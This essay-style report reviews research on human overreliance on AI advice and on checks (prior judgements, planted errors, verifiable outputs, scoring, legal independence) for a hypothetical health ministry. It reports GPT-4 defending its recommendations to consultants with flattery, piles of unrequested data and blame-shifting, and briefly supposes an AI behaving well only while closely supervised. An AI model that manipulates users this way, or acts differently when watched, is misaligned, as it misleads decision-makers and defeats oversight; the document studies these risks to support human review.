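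| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only with good advice would not have noticed any difference between them. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, presumably because they had firmer opinions to compare them with. They still got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong, though this figure is rough because the group had only five people.

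How much people know about AI also affects whether they rely on it too much, though more knowledge does not always help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in imagined national-security scenarios, sometimes with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, and officials who identify aircraft for a living might behave differently. Still, a ministry whose staff took up chatbots last year may have many people who know only a little about AI.

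### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

The aids in these experiments gave only a verdict. A chatbot also answers questions, so an official who doubts its verdict can ask for its reasons and object to them. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, examines what happened when management consultants did this.

Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. In many of the 4,339 prompts logged, the employees asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions. Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The 72 are probably those who tried to check GPT-4's work, which would mean that more than two-thirds of the consultants did not try.

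When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics and arguments for it. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered, and promised to be more careful and open, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the user. Sometimes it shifted the blame, as when it apologised for the confusion but added that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions that GPT-4 also produced large volumes of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgement.

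This seems to conflict with the finding that models often abandon a correct answer when a user asks whether they are sure. The conflict is smaller if we separate GPT-4's manner from its recommendation, because it agreed with the consultants' points and conceded small errors but still recommended the same brand. A consultant could easily conclude that the recommendation had survived a serious challenge. The tasks also differ, since a model can simply replace a one-word answer with another, whereas a business recommendation rests on many arguments, and a model that gives up one of them can always supply more.

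The consultants decided when to push back, so the logs show how GPT-4 responded but not how much its responses changed the final recommendations. An earlier BCG experiment, run by several of the same researchers, suggests the harm can be large. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a business problem they expected GPT-4 to get wrong and gave it to consultants. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than consultants without. Those who were also trained to use GPT-4 did no better than those given GPT-4 without training.

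GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may concede more readily when challenged, but the decision-maker's difficulty doesn't depend on that. If a model produces further arguments whenever somebody challenges it, whether its recommendation is good or bad, those arguments are no evidence that it is right, even though they give the decision-maker more reasons to agree.

Randazzo and his colleagues sensibly recommend that employees check facts outside the chat. They also suggest asking for neutral, academic replies instead of confident, narrative ones. That may make a reply easier to assess, but it doesn't correct the errors in it. They propose that organisations run separate AI "judge agents" to criticise the first AI's output, but these will miss any mistakes they share with it.

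### Checking the chatbot with the chatbot

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded people choosing between circular and outside checks. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and every participant got three right answers and three wrong ones from it. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button that opened a web search, or use anything else they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

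Checking depended far more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send messages to the experiment's chatbot and less likely to look anywhere else. Yazan and colleagues conclude that some of them were using the chatbot to verify its own answer. The researchers measured trust after the task, so some participants may have reported more trust because they were satisfied with the chatbot's replies.

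Participants were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent more messages than usual. This is some evidence for asking again, but the design of the experiment may explain it. The chatbot sometimes got these questions right, and the researchers had chosen one of its wrong answers to display. The chatbot could also search the web again when a participant followed up, so a second attempt had a fair chance of being better than the first. By contrast, an AI that takes its journey times from the ministry's faulty map will get the river crossing wrong every time it is asked.

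More surprisingly, visiting ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues think participants took the chatbot's answer as their starting point and stopped searching once a single page agreed with it. The researchers had also used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so participants who looked for confirmation of it were quite likely to find it.

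Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall. But they did no better on questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so the difference may be due to the kind of person who seeks a second opinion.

The chatbot's manner also had an effect. Half the participants were given a warm version, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people given the neutral version did. Only seven of the 199 mentioned its warmth when the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust.

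Surveys can easily miss circular checks. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they double-check information before acting on it, and 67% said they did. Their answers had no detectable correlation with their trust in chatbots (0.01), which seems to contradict Yazan and colleagues. But Pyae asked about habits, whereas Yazan's team recorded where people went to check. Someone who double-checks by asking the chatbot to explain itself could truthfully answer yes to Pyae's question.

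Doubt alone may not protect people either. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Some of the participants who ended up with the most errors had hesitated over a reply, but they accepted it after asking follow-up questions of the chatbot itself, which could not settle their doubt. Those with the fewest errors read the task carefully before they began, and worked more on their own once they had verified a reply. These patterns are correlations, and the researchers had told participants to use the chatbot or risk losing pay, which probably discouraged some from abandoning it.

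### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School coined the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task, as with a calculator, and keep thinking about the rest. Shaw and Nave tested the idea in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

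In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such puzzles. About a third had no AI. The others could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. Those with access opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

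In the approval formula, these two figures are *a* and *b*. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, approval by a reader like this raises the chance that its advice is right to about 82%.

The second figure covers only the first experiment, and only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. It also includes people who would have made the same mistake without help, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first. The accuracy figures are therefore a better guide to how much harm the chatbot did. News reports have nevertheless applied the second figure to people and AI in general. Constantin, for example, writes that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

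| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without pay for accuracy or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with both | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people with access to a wrong AI did about 14 points worse than people with no AI. Average confidence was 77% with the AI and 65% without it, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

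The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people without AI, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles correctly when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. If an adviser is right four times in five, their approval would raise the chance that its advice is right from 80% to about 86%. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still scored 19 points lower than similarly motivated people who worked without it. Few decision-makers get such feedback. A minister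 who closes eleven clinics may wait years to find out whether she was right, and she won't have a series of similar decisions in which to use what she learns.

The participants had some reason to rely on the chatbot. Nobody had told them that it would be wrong half the time, and even with that error rate, people who had it averaged about 51% accuracy, compared with 46% for people without a chatbot. If people relied on it to the same extent whatever its quality, access would improve their average score as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Following a good adviser without much thought can be a sensible way to answer many small questions, but it is a poor way to review the adviser, because a reviewer has to find the cases in which the adviser is wrong.

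In one study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that people who enjoy effortful thinking less were easier to persuade. A ministry might consider these traits when it chooses reviewers, although neither study tested whether doing so improves decisions.

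According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), wrong advice from an AI also made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they had a financial reason to be accurate. The AI was almost always wrong by design, so advice that is usually right might have a different effect. In the clinic case, an official could help most by writing "I don't know whether that crossing floods," since that gives the minister a reason to send someone there.

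### Why explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers

Asking an AI to explain its answers may not stop people from accepting bad ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such experiments, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin add that people who received explanations had a higher opinion of the answers and asked fewer follow-up questions. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

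Some invented figures show how explanations can make a review worse. Suppose an official accepts 80% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones without explanations, but 90% and 65% with them. The explanations lead her to accept more good advice, but they also make her approval weaker evidence that a recommendation is right. Her approval now multiplies the odds that it is right by about 1.4, down from 1.6.

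Defenders of explanations reply that these experiments used the wrong kind. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. In hard mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when the AI also highlighted its route, because checking whether the route runs through a wall is much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, where people could check the exit easily without the explanation, it made little difference.

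So an explanation helps when it makes a wrong answer easier to detect. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld made the same argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), and it fits most of the evidence. The official can't check an explanation that the AI's plan balances access against efficiency, but if the AI explains that patients from a certain village will reach their new clinic in 25 minutes by the river road, she can phone the village and ask. A ministry that wants explanations should therefore ask for ones with specific claims it can check, and assign someone to check them.

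### Sources, inconsistencies and warnings

In Sunnie Kim's experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants clicked on the sources only 22–28% of the time, and that the experimenters had made sure the sources were accurate. Some of the benefit may have come from the sites' reputation rather than their content. Outside the laboratory, an AI may cite a respectable source that doesn't support its claim, and people will notice only if they open it.

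Warren and colleagues showed 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and the two documents it was based on. In an earlier pilot with a few volunteers, they asked whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI, so they changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes. The pilot is encouraging for a ministry because it suggests that people who have the evidence in front of them and enough time will often judge for themselves.

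In the main experiment, participants named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. Participants who trusted the AI more relied on its explanations, while those with less trust relied on the documents. These findings are self-reported. The AI had used the same documents, so reading them could reveal a bad inference by the AI but not a fault in the documents themselves.

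Looking for contradictions helps a reader catch bad advice only if the AI contradicts itself and the reader notices. The clinic plan uses the same faulty map throughout, so it is consistent and might even reassure an official who has learned to look for contradictions.

Warnings are the easiest measure to introduce, but the evidence that they work is weak. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much of its advice they took when working on diagnoses. In another experiment, a measure aimed at AI as a source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims written by an AI. People can apparently believe that AI is often wrong and still accept the answer they are reading.

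Specific warnings look more promising. In research across three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. A warning that the travel times ignore seasonal road closures would give an official something to check, unlike a general warning that AI can make mistakes. But somebody has to discover the weakness before anyone can warn about it, and in the ministry's case nobody has noticed it.

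A measure that makes people more suspicious may also lead them to reject good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three measures on 400 people, including a disclaimer and the highlighting of uncertain passages. The measures reduced reliance on wrong answers but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the AI. People were sometimes more confident after making the wrong choice.

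### When people reject good advice

People can also rely on automation too little. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) called overreliance *misuse* and underreliance *disuse*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for one form of disuse. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found *algorithm appreciation* in numerical estimates, where people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm.

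The chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues also showed disuse. Participants who judged a question to be too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong, but it also led them to reject correct answers, and on balance it lowered their accuracy.

People using a good AI can get worse results than the AI gets alone. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Rejecting good advice explains only part of this gap, because many users also left out details the model needed.

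*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and reached a similar conclusion. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was better.

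Suppose an AI judges 95 of 100 plans correctly and an official, judging them separately, gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, only the AI will be right on about 19 plans, and only the official on about four. If she overrides the AI whenever they disagree, she loses 19 correct answers to keep four. If she always defers to it, she loses the four, and one of those may be the plan that cuts a district off from its clinic. She would do better to find out who is right when they disagree, which means checking only about 23 plans. These figures assume that she forms her own view before seeing the AI's answer.

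### What routine use does to skill

An official's ability to disagree usefully with an AI depends on skills that she may practise less once she has its help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the first clinical evidence that such skills can decline. It covers four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. After the AI arrived, doctors did some colonoscopies with it and some without.

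The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points is hard to attribute to chance, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

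Loss of skill is one possible explanation. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Since such tools usually raise detection, this suggests something other than skill had also changed. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to highlight something and looked less carefully when it was off, in which case the effect might be easier to reverse.

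Some loss of skill is harmless. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of mental arithmetic, which people can safely lose because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and which people use for reasoning and judgement in general. People need those abilities to notice that an AI is wrong. They present this mainly as a risk, and nobody has yet followed officials or managers for long enough to measure it.

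The Polish doctors had learned their jobs before they had AI, as had the very experienced radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions. Neither study can show how well people who have used AI since their first day of training will catch its mistakes.

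## Checks that the adviser neither designs nor runs

Experience helped some radiologists resist wrong suggestions. An official who lacks it can get some of the same protection by writing down her opinion before she sees the AI's. Other checks that don't rely on the adviser include planting errors for reviewers to find, verifying answers directly, scoring results, and legally separating the adviser from the reviewer. Each check has drawbacks, and people can get around all of them.

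### Deciding before the advice arrives

The health ministry's pilot judged the clinic mergers by cost per consultation because the AI chose that measure. Officials could have prevented this by fixing the criteria before they asked for a plan. They might have written that a plan fails if more than 2% of patients need over an hour to reach a clinic in any month. Somebody would then have had to find journey times for the wettest month. Unless they took those times from the faulty map, they would probably have discovered the flooded crossing.

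*Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026), an article by a programmer, shows why it helps to write the standard first. The programmer wrote down the correct output for a small file, then compared it with the output of two programs. In one version of the exercise, both programs had the same fault and gave the same wrong output, so only the output written in advance exposed the error. The article also warns against changing the expected output to match what a program produces. A ministry would make that mistake if it raised its one-hour limit after seeing that the AI's plan exceeded it.

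If the ministry records its own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, the advice cannot have influenced that judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and judge how likely three defendants were to be guilty. In the last case, an assessment presented as coming from an AI contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

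Most of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%. People who started with the AI's assessment scored 34.2% when they confirmed or changed it, and the difference could be due to chance. People who judged first also did worse on the other two cases, where the AI was right. Only 35.1% of them got both right, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen the AI's correct assessments.

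The ministry should keep the official's first judgement on file and investigate where it differs from the AI's plan. If she submits only a final answer, she may talk herself out of a correct objection and leave no record of it.

Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating before they confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The ratings may still be useful, since other prisoners may reoffend even less often. But officials would very likely disagree with the system more often if they wrote down their own estimates first.

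Experts also change their estimates when they see an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own earlier assessments only slightly more weight than the AI's, whether or not its advice would have improved their answers. The AI's advice influenced them more when they were short of time.

Recording a judgement first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, interrupting people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms on 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

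| Correct choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better. It hardly changed overall accuracy, which implies that people gave fewer correct answers when the AI was right. A ministry might accept that trade-off when deciding whether to close a clinic, but not for every routine letter. The three forms of forcing worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

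Other evidence is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites a study that found no significant difference in accuracy between people who decided before seeing an AI's recommendation and people who saw it first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, and some of the plans contained planted faults. After reading a plan, some participants had to identify an assumption behind it, consider what would happen if a step failed, or do both. None of these exercises significantly improved their feedback compared with a plain "Proceed" button, and one analysis suggested that the question about assumptions made it worse. The questions may have come too late, since participants had already read the plan and rated how ready it was.

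Such measures also take time. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people spent about 41 seconds on a decision when they saw only a recommendation, and 52 to 57 seconds when they saw evidence to weigh, with or without a recommendation. Forming an independent view of eleven clinic closures could take weeks. As a quicker check, an official who knows the region could spend an hour listing the districts that would worry her most in any merger.

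Staff may dislike the extra work. Participants in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. If the ministry lets staff choose the review procedure they like best, it may well end up with a weak one. Staff can also get round the rule by looking at the AI's plan before writing their "first" judgement, so the ministry should release the plan only after they have filed that judgement.

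### Planting errors for the reviewer to find

The ministry can plant some mistakes itself to find out how good its reviewers are at catching them, which even a carefully recorded judgement doesn't show. Airports have done something similar for years because security staff almost never see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter.

Many airports use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots the planted image and gives feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many planted images to have extra training and pass a test before they return to the job. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport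 caught an average of 88% of the planted images. In the approval formula, this makes *b* about 0.12 for planted threats.

Planting targets can also improve the search for real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T, and students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one. In another experiment, with two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the planted ones. If a ministry plants only wrong sums, its officials may therefore get better at finding wrong sums but not at noticing that a road floods.

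The planted errors also have to look real. Fifty-one professional screeners rated 600 planted airport images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun in plain view on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to recognise such images can score well without being good at finding weapons.

Someone must also collect and use the results. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that some airports had failed to submit their screeners' results during fiscal years 2009 to 2014. This limited the national airport security agency's ability to use the results to improve training.

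Software engineers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain in a program. *Software Quality*, a 1998 magazine article, credits the method to Harlan Mills of IBM, who described it in 1972. The ministry could do the same with a plan. Suppose an official plants 20 errors in it and gives it to a reviewer who doesn't know which they are. The reviewer finds 12 of the planted errors and 9 real ones. She has found 60% of the planted errors, so if she has also found 60% of the real ones, the number of real errors is

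9 × 20/12 = 15

About 6 real errors remain, but this is a rough estimate because 20 planted errors are too few to measure her success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 36% to 81%, which would put the total number of real errors between about 11 and 25.

The method assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, explains why the estimate may be too low if some errors are harder to spot. Reviewers mostly find the easy errors, so the estimate mostly counts those. If the ministry's reviewer catches 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the 9 real errors she found are out of about 30, so about 21 remain rather than the 6 the method estimates.

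This is a serious problem for AI advice. Tsui's experiments showed that AI models' real mistakes can be much harder to catch than planted ones. The ministry's staff also won't include a flooded crossing among the planted mistakes if none of them has thought of floods.

The 1977 report also describes a version that needs no planted errors. Two people look for errors separately and then compare lists. If one finds 20, the other finds 25, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25/6, or about 83. The second person found 30% of the errors the first person found, so her 25 are probably about 30% of the total.

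This method works badly if the two reviewers tend to notice the same errors. Suppose the ministry uses two similar AI models as reviewers, and 18 errors appear on both lists. The estimate falls to about 28, and the plan appears to have far fewer errors than it does. If the reviewers look for different kinds of error, the estimate may be too high.

Planting believable errors takes time from someone who knows the subject well. It also carries a risk that airports don't face. Their planted guns exist only on the screen, but a planted error could stay in the final plan and send patients to the wrong clinic. Someone outside the review should keep a sealed list of the planted errors and remove them all from the plan before the minister signs it. The adviser shouldn't choose the errors, because it would probably pick ones it can already recognise.

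### Answers that anyone can verify

Some advice is so easy to verify that the adviser's reliability hardly matters. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's AI model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. According to it, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse made of polynomials, so it never sends two different points to the same place.

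The counterexample takes three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and produces three new ones. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. One of its three formulas is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃

This formula gives 0 at the point (0, 0, −1/4). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), it gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. Each of the other two formulas also gives the same value at both points, so the map has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand, and computing the determinant takes only a little more algebra.

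Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was hard, he explains, because making the determinant constant would ordinarily mean satisfying about 1,300 equations with far fewer adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the result separately with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

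Asking an AI would have been a worse test. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what most mathematicians had believed about the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open, probably because its training data predated the discovery. A reader who trusted that reply would have rejected a correct result that a few lines of arithmetic can confirm.

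Most policy advice has no equivalent of those few lines. Whether the ministry should close eleven clinics depends on what patients will do next year and on how much extra travel is acceptable for a given saving. Once the clinics close, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed open. Even a purely technical claim may be hard to verify if it covers every possibility. Officials can check that a plan stays within budget, but they can't easily check the AI's claim that no cheaper plan would serve patients as well.

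The ministry can still ask for as much of the advice as possible in a form it can verify. Drawing up a rota for 300 nurses is difficult, but a simple program can confirm that nobody has to be in two clinics at once. The AI could also list each village's new journey time, so that officials can check some by driving the routes.

These checks cover only the requirements that somebody wrote down. A rota can satisfy every listed rule and still send nurses across a flooded river. Officials may also give too much weight to what they can verify, and approve the closures because the staffing sums are right.

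### Scoring results and loosening supervision

When nobody can verify advice beforehand, the ministry can score it afterwards. Goldman suggests waiting until predictions can be checked, which works better if the AI gives each one a probability. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between those probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

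Suppose the AI gives each of ten merged clinics a 90% chance of keeping its patients, and seven of them do. Its score is

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.25

Someone who said 50% every time would have scored the same. The score shows that the AI was far too confident, although seven successes out of ten may sound respectable in a report to the minister. An AI could still earn a good score by making only easy predictions, so the ministry should choose the questions and compare the score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that attendance will match last year's.

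Scores can also help an organisation decide how closely to supervise an AI. Suppose a health regulator lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the physician finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious mistakes she would recognise could still be nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. But she may miss some mistakes because she sees the AI's choice before making her own. Having a doctor prescribe for every tenth patient without seeing the AI's answer would be a stronger test. A doctor's approval also doesn't show whether the patient's skin improved, so somebody would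 have to find that out from the patient.

Acne prescriptions suit this approach because there are many similar cases, results arrive within months and most mistakes do limited harm. The ministry has only eleven closures to judge, and some effects may take years to appear. It could merge one pair of clinics first, have its own staff count patients through the rainy season, and keep the lease on the closed building until the results are in. This would delay most of the savings for a ministry that can't afford its present clinics.

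If the ministry loosens supervision in stages, each step should depend on results as well as the number of cases. The ministry should decide in advance which results would make it tighten supervision again. It also needs to know when the developer changes the model, because 500 good decisions by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. An AI that behaves well only under close supervision could pass every early stage, which is a reason to continue unannounced checks indefinitely.

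### Keeping adviser and reviewer apart by law

Any of these checks can be skipped when a minister is in a hurry or the reviewer has something to gain from approval. Some industries therefore have rules that separate the people who give advice from the people who check it.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars a firm that audits a public company from also selling it certain services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems, that would leave auditors checking their own firm's work.

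A ministry could adopt a similar rule by refusing to buy a review from the company that supplied the advice. AI developers face the same question when they decide whether to let outsiders review their models. The ministry's rule would remove one conflict of interest, but the reviewing company may still honestly make the same mistake as the adviser if both use the same underlying AI model. The auditing law also leaves another conflict in place, since companies still pay their own auditors.

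In 2011, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the mathematical models that banks use, which are a closer equivalent of AI advice. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, knowledgeable people who can identify a model's limits and get the bank to change it. They thought this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence, which are close to the conditions for a useful red team. They also expected banks to test models bought from other companies. By that standard, a ministry would have to test its AI even if it came from a reputable supplier.

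Guidance of this kind is more flexible than the ban on auditors, and regulators can revise it without a new law. It is also easier to satisfy on paper, because a bank can appoint a reviewer and record the objections without giving the reviewer enough influence to stop anything.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It requires that people who oversee high-risk AI be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much (quoted in Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*). Awareness alone may not achieve much, since general warnings changed people's behaviour little in experiments. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification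 until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

The Act became law in 2024, and its original timetable applied Article 14 to many high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date for many of them, to December 2027 at the latest. A European ministry would have to check whether its system counts as high-risk and, if so, which date applies. An AI that plans clinic networks might not count as high-risk, because it makes no decisions about individual patients.

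### When independence costs too much

Critics can object that strict independence is slow and expensive. If an outside review of the clinic plan takes six months, the ministry spends those months paying for clinics it can't afford. The reviewers may also know less than the AI, in which case letting them veto its advice may make decisions worse.

The ministry can reduce the work of checking by matching its checks to the stakes. Suppose it receives 300 recommendations from the AI in a year, and 10 of them would be hard to reverse. It could check those 10 thoroughly, along with a random 30 of the other 290. If a fault affects 15 of the routine recommendations, the sample has about an 81% chance of including at least one. If reviewers recognise the fault 60% of the time, the chance that they catch it falls to about 62%. Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. If only 3 of the 290 are faulty,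 the sample has more than a 70% chance of missing them all.

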